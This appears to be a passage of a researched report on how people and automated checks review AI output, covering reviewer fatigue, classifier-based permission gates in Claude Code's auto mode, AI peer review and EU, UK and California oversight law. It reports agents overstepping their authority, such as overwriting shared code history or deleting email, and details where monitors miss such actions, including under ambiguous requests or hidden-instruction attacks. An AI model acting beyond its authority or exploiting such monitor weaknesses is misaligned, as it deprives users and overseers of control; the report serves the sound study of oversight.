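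Some members have sued Cigna. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports that a judge dismissed some of their legal claims and let others proceed. Cigna had submitted a sworn statement that PxDx had not denied the insurance claims of three of the plaintiffs. The case was still open in October 2026, when the plaintiffs asked to represent 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

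### Twice as much code to review

A software company that doubled its output coped mainly by letting more of its work skip human review. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they join the main code.

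By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the number per reviewer had roughly doubled.

| Type of review | Share of pull requests before the increase | Share by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, the number of human-reviewed pull requests per reviewer rose by only about 60 percent, because more pull requests skipped human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

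A reviewer can read good code carefully and approve it without comment, and He and colleagues did not measure reading times or plant errors. The automated reviewers may also have raised points that people would otherwise have made. Still, the number of comments stayed flat, which suggests that human reviewers had little spare capacity for detailed feedback.

The waiting times also suggest this. He and colleagues tracked the time within which the company finished 90 percent of its merged pull requests, counting from the first saved change. It peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. But for pull requests that received a written human comment, the figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. The overall figure improved because fewer pull requests went through this slower queue.

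The share of the company's pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures would miss faults that take longer to appear. Programmers can usually reverse a code change, so lighter review is easier to defend for code than for emails to customers.

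Code submissions to open-source projects have increased similarly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the median regular contributor to public projects used in AI research and development submitted 183 percent more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same as before, but the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use.

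That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it probably reflects a few prolific people rather than AI users in general. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Their code was already reviewed less in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

### When more review lets more through

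Sending every action to a reviewer can let more danger through than sending some of them, if the extra requests tire her. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this for a person who approves a coding agent's actions. After ℓ reviews, her chance of stopping a dangerous action is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is her capacity, the number of reviews she can do before she starts to tire. If C is 25, she stops every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 60 percent after 45 reviews and 20 percent after 65, where it stays.

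Turan labelled 125 actions by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. The 83 actions in the last two groups count as dangerous. Many of the 125 are deliberately difficult, such as a disguised command to delete files or a harmless command that looks alarming. Fixed rules assigned risk scores to the clear cases, and a language model scored the rest. The simulated system sent actions at or above a chosen score to the reviewer and let the others run.

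| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent at the best setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through if the system sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When a reviewer has a capacity of 25, sending her every request lets about 12 more dangerous actions through than sending her 64 percent. At 64 percent, some dangerous actions run without review, but she is less tired when she reviews the others. While she is tiring, ten harmless requests ahead of a dangerous one can cut her chance of stopping it by 20 percentage points.

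A designer who ignored fatigue would probably choose the worse setting. Turan assigns a penalty of 50 to running an action the system should have blocked, 5 to running one without the approval it needed, and 1 to an unnecessary approval request. With a perfect reviewer who never tires, sending almost every action for approval gives the lowest total penalty.

The result comes from a simulation and follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session. Two thirds of the simulated actions are dangerous, far more than one would expect in ordinary use. The labels of safe and dangerous are also debatable. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the cautious one rated 45 actions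 safe and the pragmatic one rated 87 safe.

The result also depends on the order of review. In Turan's formula, a request at the end of a session can't make the reviewer less alert to earlier ones. If she reviewed the riskiest actions first, adding safer ones at the end would take more of her time but would never let more dangerous actions through. With a capacity of 25 and a perfect ranking, she would miss about 37 percent of the dangerous actions even if the system sent all 125, which is better than the 42 percent at Turan's best setting.

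In practice, a reviewer can reorder only the requests that are already waiting, and each agent may be unable to continue until she answers. The case for sending her fewer requests is therefore strongest when the answers are urgent. If the actions can wait a few hours, reviewing them all in order of risk may work better than letting some run without review.

### Earlier work on experts who tire

Turan credits the idea to research on "learning to defer", in which a program learns which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a person. Most early methods chose whoever was most likely to be right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that if one fraud analyst were better than her colleagues at everything, these methods would give her every case. It would make more sense to save her for the hardest ones.

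*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a system that distributes possible fraud cases within each analyst's workload limit. It estimates how likely each case is to be fraud and how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly, then assigns the cases to minimise the expected cost of mistakes. The organisation can change the limits when someone is away, without retraining the system. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 percent.

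DeCCaF's analysts don't tire. They are as accurate on the last case before their limit as on the first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, introduced a gradual decline in their system, FALCON. Its simulated expert improves over the first few cases as she warms up, and her accuracy then falls along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

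Here n is the number of cases she has handled, m is the point at which half the decline has happened, and k sets how steep the decline is. On one of the paper's example curves, for a session of 200 cases, she starts at 90 percent, reaches 100 percent after 10 cases, then drops to 85 percent after 75 and to nearly 70 percent after 120.

FALCON counts the cases it has given the human reviewer and learns by trial and error when to send her another. It may give her a difficult case early in the session but leave a similar one to the AI later, when she would probably do worse. On four collections of images, including colon tissue and photographs sorted by emotion, FALCON was more accurate than the older methods, whatever share of the cases went to the AI.

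The test favoured FALCON because the simulated experts tired in the way FALCON was built to handle. They also classified each image from scratch, so fatigue made them choose wrong answers at random. A tired person approving an agent's actions is more likely to click yes, which is the wrong answer when the action is dangerous. FALCON's experts never recover during a session, so the results can't show how much a break would help.

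There is less evidence from real workloads. Zhang and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual 50. One case can't show whether fatigue or haste caused the error.

Ordinary records don't easily fill this gap, because blocking an output hides what would have happened. *PixSim* (2026), which describes a simulator of fraud in irreversible instant payments, notes that nobody observes whether a blocked transaction was fraudulent. The simulator records whether each payment is fraudulent, whatever the analyst does. To get the same information about real reviewers, an organisation would need to plant known errors in their queues.

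## Ways to raise the catch rate, including automated reviewers

If reviewers miss too many errors, an organisation can show them better information, test them with planted errors, have them decide before they see the AI's answer, add a second reviewer, or have software check each output first. Software has the highest measured catch rates, but the best-known figures come from a company that sells it, and it misses some of the same errors people do.

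### Showing what an action will do

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, an experiment from November 2026, volunteers caught 45 percent of forbidden requests with an ordinary approval prompt and 67.5 percent with a full log of the agent's actions. The experiment also tested a display that added only the exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient, and another that contained the same facts as the log but put them together for the reader.

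In the invoice example, this last display begins with the user's restriction, quoted verbatim, that the auditor may receive only summary totals. Just above the buttons, the reviewer reads that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. She still has to notice that this breaks the restriction, but she doesn't have to work out what happened from a list of events. If she doubts the description, she can open the underlying records.

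Twenty volunteers used each display, with these results:

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved, out of 120 | Catch rate | Harmless requests rejected, out of 120 | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 66 | 45.0% | 10 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 52 | 56.7% | 12 | 23 seconds |
| Details, restriction and full log | 39 | 67.5% | 15 | 39 seconds |
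| The same facts, with the consequence summed up | 29 | 75.8% | 17 | 33 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0 percent with the ordinary prompt to 24.2 percent with the summary. Most of that drop came from giving people the facts in any form. After statistical adjustment, the summary's advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from a gain of 19.7 points to a loss of 3.8, so the summary may be no better than the log. It had no advantage on violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where readers of each display approved 7 of 30.

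People rejected slightly more harmless requests with the summary than with the ordinary prompt, and this matters more when forbidden requests are rare. If one request in 100 were forbidden and people behaved as they did in the experiment, those using the summary would stop three more forbidden requests in every 1,000, and reject 58 more harmless ones.

The volunteers saw only correct summaries. In a separate test, the software behind the summaries missed 7 of 120 violations and returned no verdict on 6 others. If a summary leaves out the crucial step, a reviewer used to relying on summaries may be worse off than one with a plain log. People can also feel better informed without making better decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants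 found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy barely changed.

Software can determine the effects of a shell command by running it in a sealed copy of the user's workspace. *Shall We Approve?* describes Caper, a system that does this with the network switched off. Caper lists the files the command changed, the protected files it read and the connections it attempted, then either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. In the paper's tests, the approver was a language model. When given only the conversation and the command, it blocked 61.8 percent of harmless commands that looked identical to dangerous ones. When also given the list of effects, it blocked 1.0 percent of them, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6 to 7.8 percent.

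The median list was under a kilobyte, short enough for a person to read, though these tests don't show how much it would help a reviewer. The method also can't cover actions like emailing a customer, because nobody can restore the customer's earlier state after a trial run.

### Seeded errors and review times

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output and treating a missed error as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. At the coffee wholesaler, the software could occasionally insert a competitor's name into a draft reply. If the sales manager approved the draft, the software would hold it back and show her what she had missed.

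Regularly planting errors might also raise the catch rate directly, because reviewers tend to stay more alert when errors are more common. But Mitchell and colleagues argue for the method and don't report a trial of it, so the size of any gain is unknown.

A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the manager catches 14 of 20, her measured rate is 70 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 percent. If she catches 70 of 100, the interval narrows to about 60 to 78 percent. Planting 100 errors at one a week would take almost two years.

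The planted errors must also resemble the ones that matter. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with deliberate hazards, staff dealt correctly with a median of six of eight items. Ninety-five percent drew up the right volume of the drug, but only 55 percent noticed a documented allergy. A hospital that tested only volumes would have concluded that its staff missed few errors.

When software and people review work in turn, an organisation can test both together. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, throughout the agents' work at AI companies and counting how many both the automated monitors and the staff miss. The count would include flaws that never reach a person. The paper notes that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review after these monitors.

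Tracking review times takes less work because it requires no planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complicated. This check would flag the average of 1.2 seconds per denial that ProPublica reported at Cigna. Long review times are much less informative, because a draft can stay open for five minutes while the reviewer is on the phone.

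If a reviewer's employer rewards longer reviews, she has a reason to leave drafts open. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this effect, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people are judged by it. They also point out that tracking reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the data in performance reviews. Using the results only to schedule breaks and adjust workloads would give reviewers less reason to game the measure.

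### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an answer first tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A system can try to prevent this by hiding the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters if people see an AI's assessment before or after giving their own judgment. In the first of two experiments, 150 people from Spain read witness statements about three crimes and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A fictitious AI system assessed the first two cases correctly and the third wrongly. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments made people less accurate, particularly if they saw the assessment before giving their own judgment.

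The researchers modelled the task on RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating first and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, although just 18 percent of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't show how often officials accept a wrong rating, because the disagreement rate may include many low-risk ratings that are right more often. But this process lets officials confirm a rating without forming their own judgment.

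People can often do better alone than with wrong advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images made up of dark and light cells. When a simulated AI gave wrong advice, participants who saw it erred 35 percent of the time, and those who had also received a warning about AI errors erred 32 percent of the time. People working without AI erred only 4 percent of the time on the same kind of image.

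Agudo and colleagues describe two other experiments that favour judging before seeing the AI's advice. In one by Buçinca, people picked which ingredient in a meal had the most carbohydrate. When the AI's advice was wrong, those who chose before seeing it did better, though some still followed it. In one by Green and Chen, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. They were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, and could then revise their own.

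Reviewers who make a judgment before seeing the AI's may also ignore good advice. Agudo and colleagues cite a study by Grgić-Hlača in which only a minority of participants changed their predictions after seeing those of a program that was right 68 percent of the time. This would be a serious drawback if the AI were much more accurate.

Judging before seeing the AI's output suits questions with a short answer, such as a diagnosis. To judge an email this way, the sales manager would have to write the whole reply herself, so the agent would save her no work. She could instead note the discount she would offer and anything the reply must not mention, then open the draft. Before reading an AI-written note, a physician could list the drugs and tests she discussed, which would help her notice if the note leaves one out. Even these short steps may be unpopular, since Mitchell and colleagues cite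 early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

### A second human reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 70 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 91 percent:

1 − (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.91

Hospitals have long experience with second reviewers, because two nurses often check a high-risk drug before giving it to a patient. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two, so the second nurse prevented about 29 percent of the errors that would otherwise have reached a patient. The study's researchers questioned whether so small a difference mattered clinically.

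*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a similar effect, a 30 percent lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking. But it also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checks lead to fewer medication errors than one. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* makes a stronger claim about what appears to be the same review, by Koyama and colleagues, saying it found double-checking ineffective as nurses carry it out.

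Most studies of double-checking didn't measure whether nurses followed the procedure. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a signed double-check may mean that two nurses checked separately, or that one agreed with what the other had just told her. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague make the procedure harder to follow. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, the median participant carried out one of the seven steps in the double-check. The medical studies are therefore better evidence about double-checks that people partly skip than about two independent checks.

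A second check can also weaken the first, since each reviewer may count on the other. If knowing that a colleague will also check lowers each reviewer's catch rate from 70 to 45 percent, the two together catch 1 − 0.55², or about 70 percent, which is the same as one reviewer working alone but at twice the cost.

Institutions may also rely on each other to do the checking. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an American case in which neither the lawyer who filed invented precedents nor the trial court caught them. The court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later overturned. The lawyer and the trial court each had reason to expect that someone else had looked the cases up.

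Two reviewers are most useful when they check different things and neither sees the other's verdict. The wholesaler's assistant could compare each price with the price list while the sales manager looks for broken promises. A second reading still adds work to a queue that may already be too long, so it makes most sense for the few outputs that could do the most damage.

### How auto mode decides

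Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a check by a second language model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code now start in auto mode by default on every plan.

Anthropic lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without going through the classifier. Programmers can usually review changes in that folder and restore older versions. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier unless the user has approved them in advance with a narrow rule. Auto mode disables rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.

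The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because those may hide an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic tried leaving this material in, the classifier got worse at recognising actions that went beyond the user's request. But without it, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a search or made it up.

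The check has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass at this point. If the model flags one, it looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | Real overreaching actions missed, out of 52 | Simulated data leaks missed, out of 1,000 |
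|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents about 81 unnecessary blocks per 1,000 harmless actions, but it also lets through more of the dangerous ones. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because frequent false alarms would bring back the interruptions that auto mode is supposed to remove.

With only 52 overreaching actions in the sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic drew these examples from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

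In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The request supports some tidying but doesn't mention overwriting history. A user who saw and understood the command would know at once whether she had meant to allow it.

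When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Auto mode compared with people

In the August 2026 study with paid testers, Anthropic ran the same 1,053 dangerous commands past the classifier, which blocked 937 of them (89.0 percent). The testers had blocked 143. Anthropic also reports that people blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, which is enough to work out the rest:

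| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and a human reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. Adding the reviewer therefore raises the catch rate by barely half a percentage point over the classifier alone, even though she has to answer every prompt.

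The testers blocked six, or 5 percent, of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. They would have blocked about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well. A more careful reviewer who caught 60 percent of those 116 would raise the combined catch rate to about 96 percent.

The 1,053 sessions may also provide weaker evidence about the classifier than about the testers. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used. A thousand people can react to the same command in different ways, but a classifier is likely to judge it much the same way each time. If there were only 20 commands, the 89 percent figure would be based on a small sample.

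Anthropic has a commercial reason to present auto mode favourably. It says customers who adopt it on business plans complete about 25 percent more proposed code changes. Anthropic also reports that, in the flagged real-world sessions, serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4 percent of those with auto mode and 6.3 percent of those with manual approval. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

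Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test whether hidden instructions could make the agent do harm. None of 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on, but only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the classifier had little to prevent in this test. A pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, was more informative. Apollo inserted simulated attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic used some of the findings to improve it.

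An independent test gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was deliberately vague. Auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. Among actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorized ones and wrongly blocked 31.9 percent of the permitted ones. The researchers stress that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent figure, because they chose unusually ambiguous tasks. The results suggest that the classifier is weakest when the user is vague, which fits Anthropic's account of its misses.

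*Shall We Approve?* compares the built-in classifier in Claude Code's auto mode with a replacement called Caper. Using Caper cut the share of tasks that ended in harm from 14.8 to 10.0 percent on one set, and from 62.7 to 6.9 percent on another in which the tools concealed the harm. The researchers designed Caper themselves. They also ran both checks on an OpenAI model, so these are not failure rates for the product Anthropic sells.

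Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In March it conceded that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every command. Auto mode is very probably an improvement for the many users who click through prompts or switch them off.

### AI reviewers of documents

Language models can also review text. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all 11 together caught 93.

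All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For one of them, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and all the data they had excluded. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that they tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. A careful human reviewer might ask about this.

An AI reviewer can catch more defects when given specific instructions about what to look for. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI auditor read faulty computer programs eight times each and found 33 of 110 defects. When instructed to look for anything the programs' visible tests didn't cover, it found 67, but its false-alarm rate on correct code rose by about 21 percentage points.

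Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and someone would have to read all of them to find the 71 errors. Some of the other comments may have pointed out real flaws in the original papers, but nobody checked.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and had 12 AI reviewers read both the altered papers and clean copies. Most of the reviewers had false-positive rates below 10 percent. The highest catch rates were 70.6 percent on astrophysics papers and 81.1 percent on machine-learning papers, but catch rates differed by about 50 percentage points among three leading models given the same instructions.

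Misreported sources, like the real cases misdescribed in Judge Neals's opinion, were the hardest errors to find in astrophysics papers. Skepthical, a system built by Zubeldia and colleagues, retrieves the cited papers and compares them with the text. It caught 46.7 percent of these errors, while no other system caught more than 26.7 percent. It had no such advantage on machine-learning papers, apparently because the models had already been trained on the literature.

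Access to records made an even bigger difference in a test by Lijo, in which an AI reviewer checked financial briefs that each contained at most one wrong figure. When it could look up only one line in a company's accounts, it caught a third of the errors. With nine lookups, it caught them all.

### What is left for people

A person who reads everything an automated check lets through has few dangerous actions left to find. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and the classifier performs as it did in March. It would let through 17 dangerous actions and about 99,500 harmless ones, so roughly one in 5,900 of the actions the person reads would be dangerous. At 16 seconds each, reading them would take her more than 440 hours, and if she did no better than the testers, she would stop one of the 17.

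It makes more sense to give her the actions with the most at stake. If 1,000 of the remaining actions affect live systems and include eight of the dangerous ones, she can spend 33 seconds on each and finish in about nine hours. If she catches 75.8 percent of the dangerous actions, as volunteers did with consequence summaries, she would stop six. She might do worse, because dangerous actions would still be much rarer than in that experiment.

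People can also decide cases that software can't. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a monitor that gives a separate verdict when evidence is missing, and suggests sending those cases to a person with a note of what is missing. In a test with 120 violations and 120 harmless requests, the monitor gave this verdict only eight times, and six of those were violations. The number could be much higher in practice, since the monitor gives this verdict more often when its records are incomplete.

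A person who sees only doubtful or flagged cases never learns what the software wrongly passed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food-benefit payments. If the AI flagged every detectable error, 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors when people reviewed only flagged cases, and 27 met it when people also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. If the AI flagged only 60 percent of detectable errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25, so ordinary review helped more when the AI missed more errors.

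Software can't catch some errors because nobody has recorded the fact that would reveal them. If only the sales manager remembers the wholesaler's promise of confidentiality, no automated reviewer can tell that the email breaks it. Once she adds the promise to the customer's record, software can check every outgoing email against it, and so can her assistant while she is on a plane.

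## What the law asks of a human reviewer

The main laws on automated decisions in the EU, Britain and California have detailed rules on human review, but none sets a minimum reading time or catch rate. One way to compare them is by how they would treat a reviewer who approves each output after looking at it for two seconds. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, Lijo's detection law predicts that she will catch about 0.7 percent of errors.

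| Rule | Applies from | What it requires | Would two seconds be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | A system that people can understand, override and stop | Possibly, because the duty falls mainly on the developer |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | 2 August 2026 | A label on some AI-generated text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | Unclear |
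| GDPR, Article 22 | 25 May 2018 | Real human involvement in significant decisions, with three exceptions | Probably not |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | 5 February 2026 | Meaningful human involvement, or safeguards for the person affected | No, according to draft guidance |
| California, SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | Corroboration before an employer relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone | Only if she could check the evidence in that time |
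| Lawyers' duties to courts | Already in force | Citations that the lawyer has checked | Yes, if the citations are right |

These rules don't cover most of the outputs in the coffee wholesaler's inbox. Offering a café chain a discount is not a significant decision about a person, and a sales agent is not normally a high-risk system under EU law. The wholesaler may be liable for breaking its promise of confidentiality, but no rule in the table requires it to have someone read the email before it is sent.

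### The power to stop a system

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers only high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires the developer to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar.

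These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

A developer who supplies a clear display and a working stop button has done much of what Article 14 requires, even if the reviewer approves each output in two seconds. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer who gives one reviewer 10,000 outputs a day would have trouble arguing that she has enough support, but the Act doesn't specify an acceptable number.

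Article 14 also mentions automation bias. Providers must supply the system in a form that enables reviewers to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on it too much. The experiments suggest this requirement won't achieve much alone. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on AI and still followed planted errors.

Article 14's requirement for a stop button is more concrete. Summer Yue had to run to another computer to stop the agent that was deleting her email. But Article 14 wouldn't have required a stop button on her phone, because an inbox assistant isn't normally high-risk.

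The strictest part of Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd on camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The Act doesn't define verification, though a two-second glance at the screen by each officer arguably wouldn't count. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

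### Text that needs no label

Article 50(4) gives publishers an incentive to review AI-generated text. An organisation that publishes such text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated or manipulated it, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus gave the makers of some existing systems until December to mark their output in a form that software can detect, but AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the delay didn't extend to the other transparency duties.

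The article doesn't define human review, so it is unclear whether a two-second look would qualify, and a publisher who relied on one would be taking a risk. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on these duties, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The exemption doesn't depend on whether the reviewer finds any errors. Suppose an editor at an EU news site reads an AI-written article and misses several invented quotations, as happened with the quotations at Ars Technica. The site can still publish the article without a label, even though a label might have led readers to check the quotations themselves.

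Editorial responsibility may be a stronger safeguard than the reading itself. A publisher who is responsible for the text can face a libel claim or a demand for a correction, and so has a reason to check it carefully.

### When a person's signature doesn't count

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

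The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an employer could pay someone just to click Approve. EU data protection authorities tried to close it in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, human oversight must be meaningful rather than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A two-second approval would probably fail that test, though the guidelines set no minimum review time.

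In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU considered an earlier step in the process, the calculation of a credit score. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked for details of her score, and SCHUFA refused to explain how it had weighed her data. It argued that it only produced scores and that the lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

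The Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither SCHUFA, which calculated the score, nor the lender would have had to answer for the decision. SCHUFA could have said that it decided nothing, while the lender could have said that its loan officer made the decision and would not have known how the score worked.

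After SCHUFA, a process with a person at the end can still fall under Article 22, depending on how much the final decision relies on the software. The Court didn't say how often a loan officer must disagree with a credit score to avoid drawing strongly on it.

In a 2026 case, no person seems to have been involved. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22, and National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* describes what appears to be the same case without naming the company. A platform's software deactivated accounts when it detected suspected fraud or low ratings, nobody assessed the individual cases, and 171 people complained. The fine can be appealed. According to the National Law Review article, a nominal review of such decisions would be unlikely to suffice, but the authority didn't have to decide how much review would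 have been enough.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, under which a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may now make most such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them object, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. The data protection regulator, the ICO, describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

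The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the most detailed account of what a reviewer must do. The reviewer needs training in the system's logic and limitations, authority to change the outcome, and discretion to use that authority. She must consider the data behind each decision. The guidance in effect requires a review window, because she must be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while she can still change it.

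The guidance also rules out relying on spot checks. If a manager reviews one decision in ten, the other nine are still solely automated.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, gives an example very close to the two-second case. Hiring software gives each applicant a red, amber or green score. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green applicants and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button each time.

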